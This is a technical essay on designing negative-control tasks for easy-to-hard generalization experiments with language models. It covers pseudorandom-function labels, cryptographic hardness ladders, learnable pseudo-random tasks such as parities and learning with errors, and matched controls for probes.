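The simplest construction keeps the questions, difficulty ratings and division into training and test sets from the real experiment, and replaces only the answers. Each new label is one bit of F<sub>k</sub>(text), where k is a fresh key and text is the question exactly as the model will see it. HMAC, a standard function available in most programming languages, can serve as F. For four-option questions, the experimenter computes F<sub>k</sub>(text, 1) and F<sub>k</sub>(text, 2) and uses the two bits to pick an option, which makes the chance level 25%. Bogdanov and Rosen prove that extending the output in this way preserves security, with a loss proportional to the number of bits.

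HMAC's usual use, authenticating messages, illustrates the guarantee. The sender and receiver share a key k. The sender attaches F<sub>k</sub>(message) to each message as a tag, and the receiver recomputes the tag to check who sent it. A forger who has seen tags for any number of messages, including ones the forger chose, still cannot produce the tag for a new message. A keyed label is a one-bit tag on a question, so predicting it better than chance would be a step toward forgery.

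This construction preserves more of the original experiment than the others do, but "easy" no longer means anything, because a model can memorize the easy labels but cannot learn a rule from them. In the real experiment the model does learn a rule, so the control would not reveal a fault that appears only in models that have learned one.

With new labels, the control also can't detect faults that depend on the old ones. A model that memorized the true answers to the hard questions during pretraining would score at chance on the control, because those answers don't help it predict keyed labels, but its score in the real experiment would still be inflated. The same is true if the model relies on a shortcut, such as a remark that usually accompanies the correct solution. A clean result is therefore evidence about data handling, tuning and grading, but not about contamination of the original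 answers.

### A ladder of sizes

In most real tasks, hard problems are longer or deeper versions of easy ones. A ladder imitates this by using a cryptographic problem at different sizes. Each problem on the ladder might list some inputs with their labels under a fresh *b*-bit key, and the solver would have to label one more input. If the problem lists *b* + 32 labels, almost certainly only one key fits them.

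An 8-bit key has only 256 possibilities, and a model could learn to try them all. The same procedure is correct for a 128-bit key but would never finish. Unlike keyed labels on real questions, the ladder thus has a rule that a model can learn on the easy problems.

The guarantee for the hard class depends on drawing every key independently. The algorithm is public, so anyone can choose small keys and produce easy problems. Training on the experimenter's easy problems therefore gives the model nothing an attacker could not have made alone. This argument fails if the keys are related. Suppose the 40-bit key is the first part of an 80-bit key, which in turn is the first part of a 120-bit key. A model could then find the 120-bit key 40 bits at a time, in about 3 × 2<sup>40</sup> trials instead of 2<sup>120</sup>.

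Generalization is not guaranteed to fail at intermediate key lengths, because key search is still feasible for 40-bit and 64-bit keys. Success there could come from extra computation or from a better method, and models do sometimes carry a method from small problems to larger ones, so only success on the longest keys counts as an alarm.

Quantities other than key length can also set the difficulty. For example, AES with a 128-bit key repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Versions with one or two rounds are easy to break, so the experimenter can vary the number of rounds and keep the key length fixed. Problems of every difficulty then look alike, whereas harder RSA problems have a longer modulus, and a model may fail on them because of the length alone.

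### Trapdoor instances

For some hard problems, the experimenter can choose the answer first and build the problem from it. For example, multiplying two primes is fast, but recovering them from the product is believed to be infeasible when they are large and random. The experimenter draws the primes, shows the model the product, and asks for a factor. The experimenter can then check the model's answer by dividing the product by it, so a mistake in an answer key can't raise the score.

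The easy class can consist of products of the same length whose two primes are close together. Fermat's factorization method finds such primes quickly. It rounds the square root of the product up to a whole number, squares that number, subtracts the product, and checks whether the remainder is a perfect square. If it isn't, the method tries the next whole number. For 8,051, the rounded root is 90. Since 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², the factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. For two independently drawn large primes, this search would take far too long. Random self-reducibility does not rule out this easy class, because the argument about cube roots held within a single modulus, and here each problem has its own modulus.

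Anyone can make easy products by multiplying primes that are close together, so training on them doesn't teach a model how to factor the hard ones. A model that factored the hard products after this training would amount to an efficient factoring algorithm.

Cube roots can supply yes/no labels for experiments that need them. The experimenter chooses a random *x*, shows the model N and x³ mod N, and uses the last bit of *x* as the label. For the easy items, N is small or *x* is small enough that its cube stays below N. *RSA and Rabin Functions* proves that guessing this last bit with any non-negligible advantage is as hard as recovering all of *x*, up to polynomial factors. Labels based on the Jacobi symbol of *x*, a quantity that is almost always 1 or −1, would be trivial to predict, because x³ mod N has the same Jacobi symbol and a short calculation finds it without the prime factors of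 N.

An experimenter who wants to label a number without having chosen its root needs the trapdoor, a secret that makes inversion easy. In a survey of the difficulty of breaking RSA, Boneh uses the term for the decryption exponent *d*. For cubing mod N = 5 × 11, the experimenter uses the primes to compute (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Then *d* = 27 works because 3 × 27 is one more than a multiple of 40. Raising 13 to the 27th power mod 55 gives 7, the cube root of 13.

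The drawback is that this approach relies on a more specialized assumption. According to LibreTexts' *The Hardness of Factoring N*, the best known way to invert RSA is to factor the modulus, and factoring is believed to be hard for classical computers. A large quantum computer could factor efficiently. Even classical methods are much faster than trying every possible factor, so the numbers must be far longer than a PRF key. The primes must also be properly random, because if two products share a prime, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor finds it immediately, as it finds 11 from 55 and 77. Learning to search near the square root also doesn't help a model with the hard class, whereas easy and hard questions in a real dataset usually require overlapping skills.

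### Forward computation and inversion

Labels from a public hash function do not make a valid control, although they seem simpler to produce. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Suppose the experimenter labels each question with the last bit of its hash. Because the function has no key, anyone can compute the labels for the hard questions efficiently with a line of code. If a model fails, this shows only that it could not carry out 64 rounds of bit arithmetic without running code. If a later model succeeds, perhaps because it has a code interpreter, its success does not reveal a fault in the experiment.

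Keeping the choice of hash function secret gives little protection. Ten popular functions, 256 output bits and ten text formats make 25,600 candidate rules, fewer than the 32,768 possible values of a 15-bit key, so a quick search would find the right one. Random labels from a software generator with a popular seed, such as 0 or 42, have the same flaw.

Bogdanov and Rosen stress that the definition of a pseudorandom function makes sense only if the key stays secret. They open their survey with a challenge from Alan Turing, who had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. Turing defied anyone to predict its outputs for untried numbers. If he had published the program, anyone could have met the challenge by running it.

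A valid task needs either a secret key or an inversion. Adding a key takes one more line of code, because HMAC builds a keyed function from an ordinary hash function. For an inversion, the experimenter picks a random 256-bit string, shows the model its hash and asks for a string that produces that hash. The model should have to give the whole string, because some input bits can be easy to recover even when the function is hard to invert. For example, a function that hashes the first half of its input and copies out the second half is still hard to invert, but it reveals half of the input bits. Yes/no labels based on a single input bit therefore need a separate proof that the bit is hard to predict, like the one for the last bit in RSA.

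The table compares the four constructions.

| Construction | What makes an item easy | What is protected | Assumption | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, inputs split in two | The model has a constrained key for it | The whole hard half, even from a model with the program for the easy half | A secure pseudorandom generator | Without the constrained key, or the ability to use it, both halves are equally hard |
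| Real questions with keyed labels | Its original difficulty rating | The label of every question not used in training | A secure PRF | The easy set teaches no rule, and faults tied to the original answers disappear |
| Ladder of sizes | A short key, few rounds or a small modulus | Only the top of the ladder | No attack on the full size is much faster than the best known one | No guarantee in the middle, and none at the top if keys are related |
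| Trapdoor instances | A special structure, such as two close primes | Instances with large, independently drawn primes | Factoring, or inverting RSA, is infeasible | Needs very long numbers, and the easy method has no bearing on the hard class |

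## Tasks that look unlearnable but are not

Labels that look like coin tosses can also come from the random number routine in a programming library, which is quicker to use than a pseudorandom function, or from several problems in learning theory on which neural networks usually fail. A trial run on one of these tasks will often end at chance accuracy on the hard items, but this is weak evidence that the task is a sound negative control, because a different model, a longer run or a better set of examples might still succeed. Ordinary neural networks have learned three kinds of random-looking task, and easy examples helped a great deal in all three cases.

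### Ordinary random number generators

A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = (a·x<sub>t</sub> + c) mod m

The multiplier *a*, the increment *c* and the modulus *m* stay fixed. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the generator produces

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then starts again. The sequence looks disordered, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 run 1, 0, 3, 2 over and over. Every number also differs by exactly 8 from the one eight places earlier, so someone who has seen the first eight numbers can write down the other eight.

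Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue such sequences. The test sequences used multipliers and increments absent from training, so the models had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence. With the same modulus *m* in training and testing, two-layer models succeeded for *m* up to 2<sup>32</sup>. The number of earlier terms they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of *m*, so a modulus 16 times larger required only about twice as many. Six-layer models also succeeded on moduli absent from training, up to 2<sup>16</sup>, although the threshold for success there was 60% accuracy.

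The researchers also examined a one-layer model trained with m = 2,048 and found that it relied on the same kind of pattern as in the toy sequence. It predicted each number mainly from the number 2<sup>k</sup> places back, for the largest *k* that the context allowed, and copied that number's last *k* binary digits. Its accuracy jumped each time the context length reached another power of two.

Library designers try to hide these patterns. A permuted congruential generator runs the same formula on a hidden number, then shifts, rotates and mixes the binary digits and outputs only some of them. The popular Python numerical library NumPy uses one by default. Generators of this type pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, with a modulus of 2<sup>49</sup>, while the plain type needs 2<sup>88</sup>.

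The extra mixing made prediction harder but did not prevent it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models with up to 52 million parameters on permuted generators with moduli m from 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>22</sup>. The models reached 90% accuracy after seeing about ½√m numbers, which is 128 numbers for a modulus of 2<sup>16</sup> and 1,024 for 2<sup>22</sup>. Hiding the type of generator or most of its output also did little to prevent prediction. A single model trained on four types of generator at once exceeded 90% accuracy after 512 numbers. When a plain generator with m = 2<sup>16</sup> revealed only the top binary digit of each number, which is the kind of digit an experimenter would use as a yes/no label, a model predicted the 256th digit correctly 95% of the time.

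Tao and Barkeshli found that, within their training budget, models could learn moduli of 2<sup>20</sup> and above only with the help of training on smaller moduli. At m = 2<sup>20</sup>, a model trained from scratch was stuck at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. A model that started with weights trained on the modulus 2<sup>18</sup> skipped the long plateau, learned faster and finished with higher accuracy. Mixing in some sequences from the smaller modulus (1% of the data at first, fading to none) helped further. Part of the reason is that the models' weights grouped numbers by their patterns of binary zeros, and this grouping stayed the same from one modulus to the next.

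What the models learned from easy instances of a pseudorandom task carried over to hard ones, which should be impossible in a negative control. This is not strictly easy-to-hard generalization, because the models also trained on sequences from the large modulus. A much longer run might also have succeeded without the easy data.

The learned method is far from working on full-size generators. NumPy's default has a modulus of 2<sup>128</sup>, and if the ½√m pattern continued, a model would need to see 2<sup>63</sup> numbers, about nine quintillion. Conventional code-breaking does work at that size. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the generator's hidden number from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 processor-hours. The attacker must know the multiplier, the modulus and the mixing rule, which are all in NumPy's public source code.

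An experimenter could shuffle the questions so that a model never sees the labels in the order the generator produced them. That would make prediction harder, but there is no proof of how much harder. A statistical test suite can't show this either, because it tests only for a fixed list of patterns. By contrast, the cryptographic generators that Finzi and colleagues discuss must pass every efficient test.

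### Parities

A parity task is the noisy parity problem without the wrong labels. The label is "odd" or "even", depending on how many ones a binary string has in a secret set of positions. If the secret positions are 2, 3 and 6, for example, the string 01001100 has ones in positions 2 and 6, so its label is "even".

Parities are a classic hard case for neural networks when every digit is a fair coin toss. Training adjusts a network in small steps that should each reduce the error a little, so it works best when a partly correct answer scores better than a wrong one. On a parity, someone who knows only four of the five secret positions predicts the label correctly 50% of the time, no better than someone who knows none, because the fifth digit flips the answer half the time. A string of 100 digits has about 75 million possible sets of five positions, and every wrong set gives the same 50% accuracy.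 *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) cites a proof that for gradient training with limited numerical precision, the computation needed grows as the string length raised to a power proportional to the number of secret positions.

Strings that consist mostly of zeros remove the difficulty. Suppose the secret set has *k* positions and each digit is a one with probability *p*. Among strings that have a one at a given position, the share of odd labels is

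- (1 + (1 − 2p)<sup>k−1</sup>) ÷ 2 if the position is in the secret set
- (1 − (1 − 2p)<sup>k</sup>) ÷ 2 if it is not

At p = ½, both expressions equal 50%, and the labels carry no information about any single position. For a secret set of five positions, the table compares that case with sparse strings, in which 1% of the digits are ones.

| Share of odd labels when a given digit is a one | Half of the digits are ones | 1% of the digits are ones | 1% ones, and 10% of the labels are wrong |
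|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the secret set | 50% | 96% | 87% |
| Digit outside the secret set | 50% | 5% | 14% |

In 3,000 sparse strings, each position will hold a one about 30 times. That is enough to identify the five secret positions by counting, even if a tenth of the labels are wrong. Anyone who knows those positions can label every hard string.

Neural networks can use the same information. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) trained networks on a parity over five of 100 digits, using a dataset of mostly coin-toss strings and a small share of sparse ones like those in the table. Training on the sparse strings first reduced the number of examples required, most of all when 1% of the dataset was sparse. With that ordering, 100,000 examples were enough, and parities over more positions were hardly more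 difficult. When half of the strings were sparse, the ordering no longer helped. The network could also learn the five-digit parity without any sparse strings, from a million coin-toss strings, so the task was learnable either way but took more examples without the sparse ones.

They also proved that the order of the examples can matter. When sparse strings are rare enough, a two-layer network trained on them first can learn a parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to the string length *d*. Without that ordering, any fully connected network of similar size needs at least on the order of *d*² steps. The lower bound applies to gradient training with random noise added to each step, because nobody knows how to prove such bounds for training without the noise.

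An experiment by Cornacchia and Mossel shows how misleading a parity could be as a negative control. They trained a small network on a parity over 20 of 100 digits, at first using only strings in which one digit in 40 was a one. The network learned these strings, but its error on strings generated by fair coin tosses stayed at 50%. When they switched to training on coin-toss strings, that error quickly fell to zero. A network trained only on coin-toss strings had learned nothing after 25,000 passes.

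The easy labels were enough to identify the secret positions, so a learner that tried parities as a hypothesis could have scored 100% on the hard strings with the same training data. The chance-level score after the sparse phase came from a limitation of this network, which a later model might not have. If the experiment had ended there, the task would have looked like a perfect negative control, with success on the easy items and chance accuracy on the hard ones.

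Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, solves parities exactly without any sparse strings. Each labeled string gives a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per position for whether that position is in the secret set. For strings of 100 digits, slightly more than 100 random examples are enough to find the set. A language model that can run code would only need to try parity as a hypothesis.

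Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong. But if the experimenter defines "easy" as "few ones", the task is still learnable, because counting works on sparse strings even with noisy labels.

A parity task can still support a sound control if the hard strings use a different secret set from the easy ones. Cornacchia and Mossel define a Hamming mixture, a function that computes parity over one secret set of bits for strings with few ones and over an unrelated set for all other strings. They prove that for any training schedule with a bounded number of stages, noisy gradient training fails to learn some Hamming mixture, because training on strings with few ones doesn't help to find the second set.

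For a negative control, the experimenter would supply labels only for the sparse strings and choose the second set by tossing a coin for each position. Each hard label is then a fair coin toss given the training data, without any hardness assumption. The easy class also has a rule that a model can learn, which keyed labels on real questions lack. The drawback is that if slightly more than 100 hard labels leaked, Gaussian elimination would recover all the others, whereas leaked PRF labels don't help predict the rest.

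### Learning with errors

Learning with errors is a much more serious candidate, because new encryption standards depend on it. The secret *s* is a list of *n* whole numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo *q*. An example consists of a random list *a* of the same length and the number

b = a<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>s<sub>n</sub> + e (mod q)

where *e* is a small random error. With q = 17, s = (1, 0, 1, 1) and a = (5, 12, 9, 14), the sum is 5 + 9 + 14 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. An error of 1 makes b = 12.

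Gaussian elimination would find the secret if there were no errors, but each step combines the errors until they obscure the answer. For suitable choices of *n* and *q*, no one knows a polynomial-time method for finding the secret, even on a quantum computer. Oded Regev, who introduced the problem in 2005, showed that it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To anyone without the secret, the values of *b* look like random numbers. An experimenter might therefore label an input "yes" when *b* is in the upper half of its range and expect the labels to be unlearnable.

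*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was the first attack on the problem to use a transformer. Slightly simplified, the attack has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict *b* from *a*, using many examples with the same secret.
2. When its predictions become somewhat better than chance, add about q/2 to one coordinate of an input and compare the model's predictions before and after.
3. If the prediction barely changes, the secret has a 0 in that position. If it moves by about q/2, the secret has a 1.
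4. Check the complete guess against the examples. With the right secret, only the small errors are left over.

The attacker can choose any input in the second step, because the queries go to the trained model and not to the person who holds the secret. The model doesn't have to be accurate, and the attack often succeeded soon after the model began to learn.

This first version worked only on very simple secrets, which were lists of up to 128 digits with three ones and the rest zeros. There are 341,376 such lists of length 128, so a computer could have tried them all. When the secret numbers could take any value, the models failed at every length above two.

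Later versions added a preprocessing step called lattice reduction, which adds and subtracts examples to make most coordinates of *a* small but also makes the errors larger. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress through two 2023 versions, PICANTE and VERDE, and reports the best results so far. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) provides large preprocessed datasets for five settings, with baseline results from existing attacks. The table gives selected results for secrets made of zeros and ones.

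| Attack | Year | Length of secret | Size of modulus | Most ones in a recovered secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (Wenger and colleagues) | 2022 | 128 | 8 bits | 3 |
| PICANTE | 2023 | 350 | 32 bits | 60 |
| VERDE | 2023 | 512 | 41 bits | 63 |
| Baseline (Saxena and colleagues) | 2025 | 512 | 12 bits | 6 |
| Baseline (Saxena and colleagues) | 2025 | 1,024 | 26 bits | 6 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 2026 | 256 | 20 bits | 70 |
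| Alfarano and colleagues | 2026 | 512 | 28 bits | 12 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 2026 | 512 | 41 bits | 75 |

The size of the modulus matters so much because lattice reduction works better when the modulus is large. The last column shows the best case, and the attack fails on many secrets with the same number of ones. Alfarano and colleagues estimate that their attack would recover 38% of secrets with 70 ones at length 256, and 63% of those with 75 ones at length 512. Training a model took about five days on one graphics processor, but preprocessing for the whole project took about 42 million processor-hours.

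Part of their improvement came from repeating training examples more often, a change that an experimenter could easily overlook. In tests without lattice reduction, on secrets of length 64 with five ones, models that saw each of 50 million examples twice recovered no secrets. Models that saw the same number of examples ten times each recovered secrets both with and without errors in the data. Using larger models made no difference in the range the researchers tried. A control task that gave chance accuracy under the first training recipe could therefore have given above-chance accuracy under the second, without a leak or new mathematics.

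These attacks can also work without neural networks. *NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) used a form of linear regression that treats sums larger than the modulus as outliers. It recovered zero-one secrets of length 350 and some sparse secrets in settings modeled on Kyber, the encryption scheme behind one of the new US standards.

Machine-learning attacks are still far from recovering secrets like those used in practice. In one version of Kyber, the secret has 512 numbers between −3 and 3, of which about 350 are typically nonzero, and the modulus has 12 bits. In the closest setting in the table, the best attack recovered secrets with six ones, or with seven nonzero numbers when the values could be −1, 0 or 1. Learning with errors could therefore provide good hard labels, provided that the secret is dense, the inputs are random and the easy examples don't reveal the secret.

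### How easy examples give the secret away

The last of those conditions is difficult to meet in an easy-to-hard experiment. Learning with errors is hard for a model because the sum wraps around, starting again from zero when it passes *q*. Wenger and colleagues tested this by limiting the size of the coordinates of *a* so that the sum wrapped around less often. With secrets of length 50, the densest secret they could recover then had 15 ones, up from four.

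Easy examples can also help a model with inputs that wrap around the modulus many times. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257, a task with no secret and no errors. They counted an answer as correct if it was off by no more than 0.5% of the modulus, which guessing achieves about 1.2% of the time. A model trained in the usual way on random inputs scored 1.3%. After the researchers added training examples in which many of the numbers were zero, and changed the loss function to suit modular arithmetic, the score on random inputs rose to 99.8%. The same model still learned almost nothing with the new loss function alone. During training, the models learned sums with few nonzero terms first and longer sums later.

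If the easy class is simple enough, an experimenter can recover even a realistic secret without a neural network. Suppose the secret and errors are like Kyber's, with n = 512 and q = 3,329, and an input counts as easy if all its coordinates are −1, 0 or 1. The sum then has a typical size of about 23, far below the 1,664 at which it would wrap around, so the modulus has no effect. Ordinary linear regression on 1,000 random easy inputs estimates each secret number with a typical error of about 0.07, and rounding gives all 512 exactly. The experimenter can then predict *b* for every hard input, apart from the small error *e*.

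The hard labels in this example are as difficult to predict as the output of a modern encryption scheme, and no known method could predict them after training only on random inputs. The control still fails, for the same reason as one built on a weak PRF, because the guarantee covers only random inputs and the experimenter has selected the easy ones.

The rule for choosing a task is therefore that **the hard labels must stay unpredictable given the easy labels actually supplied**. It isn't enough that they are unpredictable from other hard examples. In symbols, let E be the easy set with its labels. For every efficient learner A and a hard input *x* with a balanced yes/no label, the requirement is

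P(A(E, x) = label of x) ≤ ½ + a negligible amount

Published hardness results are usually proved for a random sample rather than E, so the experimenter has to check whether the argument still holds for E.

One way to check a negative control is to ask whether someone with no information about the hard labels could have produced an easy set that no efficient learner could tell from the real one. If so, the easy set can't help with the hard labels, since any learner could have made its own. PRF labels pass this test because no efficient learner can tell them from coin tosses. The easy half of a Hamming mixture passes because its secret set is unrelated to the hard half's secret set. Sparse strings labeled with the same parity as the hard strings fail because only someone who knows the secret positions could have labeled them.

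Whether a learning-with-errors task passes the test depends on whether its easy and hard classes share a secret. The task passes if the easy class consists of short lists with a different secret from the hard class, just as a ladder of sizes passes if its small problems have independent keys. It fails if the easy inputs have small coordinates and the same secret as the hard class, however large *n* and *q* are.

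## Matching the control to the real experiment

Unpredictable hard labels make success on a control task impossible, but a valid negative control must also share the real experiment's sources of bias, because it can detect only the faults that also occur in it. Suppose the real experiment uses hard science questions whose answers sit in a folder that the model can read. If the control used factoring problems, with its answers on another machine and its own grading program, the model would score at chance on it and the leak would go undetected.

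Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, express this with two probabilities. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the control raises an alarm when the main experiment is sound, and p<sub>1</sub> the probability that it does so when the experiment has a particular fault. After a clean control, Bayes' rule gives

odds of sound versus faulty = earlier odds × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)

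This example starts with even odds that the real experiment is free of the fault and a false-alarm rate p<sub>0</sub> of 5%. If the control would detect the fault 80% of the time (p<sub>1</sub> = 80%), a clean result raises the odds to 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75 to 1. If p<sub>1</sub> is only 10%, the odds rise to 1.06 to 1. If the fault cannot occur in the control, p<sub>1</sub> equals p<sub>0</sub> and a clean result does not change the odds.

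Epidemiologists have to find a suitable control variable in existing data, and Bots and colleagues stress that nobody can test whether it shares the main result's bias. They cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which only 4.3% explained why they assumed a shared bias and 43.5% did not specify the type of bias. An experimenter who trains models can instead build the control by changing the labels and rerunning everything else, and can add a fault on purpose to see whether the control detects it.

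### What has to stay the same

Eggers and colleagues recommend changing the original analysis just enough to remove the effect. One of their examples is a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas, who found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties, though those places may have favored Russia anyway. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore repeated the analysis with the signal for Russian sports channels, which should be subject to the same bias but have no political effect, and the association disappeared.

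In an easy-to-hard experiment, the smallest such change is to relabel the real questions with a PRF. The control should then keep the same

- question text and answer options, because duplicates and formatting quirks come with them
- length, because a long question may exceed the model's input limit
- label balance, which sets the chance level
- division into easy and hard questions
- prompts, including any solved examples
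- tuning procedure, including the range of settings it tries
- rule for choosing a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model from partway through training
- grader, including the code that extracts an answer from the model's text.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) includes closely matched controls. The researchers asked a model with extra training in programming to choose between two ordinary words in 5,664 prompts that had nothing to do with code. A second model, trained only on those choices, solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems. In the strictest control, the second model saw the same prompts and the same words in the same quantities, but with the pairing between prompts and words scrambled. It solved 45.9%. The difference of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.2 to 9.6) can't come from the prompts, the word frequencies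 or the amount of training, which were the same in both runs.

Label balance needs particular care. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports an experiment that used probes, which are small classifiers, to read an object's color from a language model's internal states. A probe succeeded if the right color was among its ten best guesses, and success rates exceeded 88% in all six models. But the dataset has only about eight colors, so a probe that always lists the common ones will rarely miss. Probes trained on control labels did equally well, and this comparison prevented six false discoveries.

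The labels must also be shuffled at the right level. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests models that identify dementia from recordings of brain activity, where each participant contributes many short segments. Its main control shuffles diagnoses between participants and gives all of a participant's segments the same new diagnosis. Shuffling the segments' labels individually would have hidden an important fault, because recognizing a participant would not have helped a model predict those labels. For one model, the probability of ranking a random Alzheimer's patient above a random healthy person fell from 0.836 with real labels to an average of 0.503 over 100 shuffles. Another test, which separated two kinds of dementia, was inconclusive, with 0.670 for real labels and 0.517 ± 0.106 for shuffled ones.

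Reworded copies of a question raise the same issue. In the real data they share an answer, but F<sub>k</sub>(text) gives each wording an unrelated label. A model that memorized one copy from the easy set could use it to answer another copy in the hard set, but only in the real run. The experimenter should look for copies first, give each group of copies a number, and compute the label from that number.

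A control can copy the tuned settings from the real run, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where the control probes reuse the penalty chosen for the real ones. Copying keeps the final runs alike but hides any fault in how the settings were chosen. Hase and colleagues, for example, picked a length limit by looking at accuracy on the hard test questions. To reproduce that kind of bias, the control has to repeat the tuning from the start with the new labels. The bias can be substantial. On 400 four-option questions, 20 checkpoints that guess independently will average 25%, but the best of them will typically score about 29%.

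Difficulty ratings may be based on which models answered each question correctly, as in Kordi et al. The control should copy the original ratings, because ratings based on random labels would be noise. Worked solutions are a bigger problem because they lead to the original answer and would contradict the new one. A keyed-label arm is therefore a matched control for training on answers alone, or for reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer, but not for training on written reasoning.

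### What keyed labels can and cannot detect

The table lists common faults in an easy-to-hard experiment and whether relabeling the real questions would expose them.

| Fault | Would keyed labels expose it? |
|---|---|
| A question is in both the easy and the hard set | Yes, if both copies get the same new label |
| The model can read the hard answers in a file | Yes, if the new answers replace the old ones in that file |
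| The grader accepts wrong answers | Yes, if it also does so for the new labels |
| Someone chose settings or checkpoints by accuracy on the hard test | Yes, if the control repeats the choice |
| The model memorized the benchmark's answers in pretraining | No |
| A feature of the text, such as the length of an option, predicts the original answers | No |
| The "hard" questions are easy for the model | No |

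The control can miss an answer leak if the experimenter relabels the data too late. Suppose a preparation script sorts the hard questions by answer before saving them, so their order reveals the labels. If the experimenter relabels the sorted file, the order no longer reveals the labels, and the control doesn't detect the leak in the real experiment. The experimenter should therefore relabel the raw dataset before any other step.

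Keyed labels cannot expose memorized answers, but training on keyed easy labels and then grading the hard test against the original answers gives some information about them with little extra work. Canavan and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, a prompt whose solved examples have random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar control, which shuffles a probe's training labels but not its test labels.

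If a model does as well after keyed training as after real training, the content of the easy labels contributed nothing. The model must have gotten its answers elsewhere, perhaps from memory or from science it learned in pretraining. This measurement can't distinguish the two. A low score is also ambiguous, because training on random labels may teach a model to ignore what it knows.

An experimenter who can name a shortcut in the text can check for it more directly. The chain-of-thought study tested whether its probes did more than exploit a state's position in the chain of reasoning, since states at earlier positions succeeded more often. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so that position predicts the labels as well as before and nothing else helps. An experimenter could do the same with science questions by shuffling answers among questions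 of the same length or subject. Accuracy on this control shows how well the shortcut works by itself, so it may well exceed ordinary guessing without indicating a leak.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers have used random labels as a control for years, mainly with probes. A probe might predict each word's part of speech from a model's internal states. If it succeeds, either the model represents parts of speech or the probe has learned the task from its own training data.

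To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. They drew the tags in their real proportions, so the label balance stayed similar, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

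"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on real tags, but the second is so good at memorizing that its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

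Most words in the test also occur in the training data, so a probe can memorize their random tags, and a score of 71.2% on them is not a cause for concern. A control for easy-to-hard generalization has to rule out memorization by testing only on questions that are not in the training data.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controlled baselines but object to this one. They point out that a lookup table solves the control task as well as anything can: it returns the tag it saw in training, and the most common tag for a new word. Its accuracy is

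1 − (share of test words that are new) × (share of tags that are not the most common one)

Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorization is part of knowing a language. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the choice between saying that the model represents the tags and saying that the probe learned them. They argue that if a probe can recover the tags from the internal states, those states contained the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much.

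They propose keeping the labels unchanged and removing information from the input instead. Their baseline replaces each internal state with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. The language model BERT gave better estimates of parts of speech than this baseline in only five of eleven languages.

The lookup-table objection no longer applies when every hard question is new. With 100% new items, the formula reduces to the share of the most common label, which is the chance level. Pimentel and colleagues' complaint that random tags produce a trivial task unlike natural language still applies. A model can only memorize keyed labels on science questions, so that task is equally unlike science.

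The control score depends on the language model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) replaced the probe with a trained prefix that steers GPT-2 toward the answer. With random tags, this method scored 74.5% on the pretrained GPT-2 but only 7.7% on a copy with random weights, close to the 6.6% from always giving the most common tag. The ability to memorize arbitrary labels came largely from pretraining, so a control should start from the same pretrained model as the real run. A smaller substitute might fail to exploit a leak that the real model exploits easily.

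Control tasks are now routine in this field, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard baseline. Many of these controls give clean results. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), for example, probes on 13 models averaged 33.2% on a three-way task with shuffled labels, compared with 69% to 91% with real labels.

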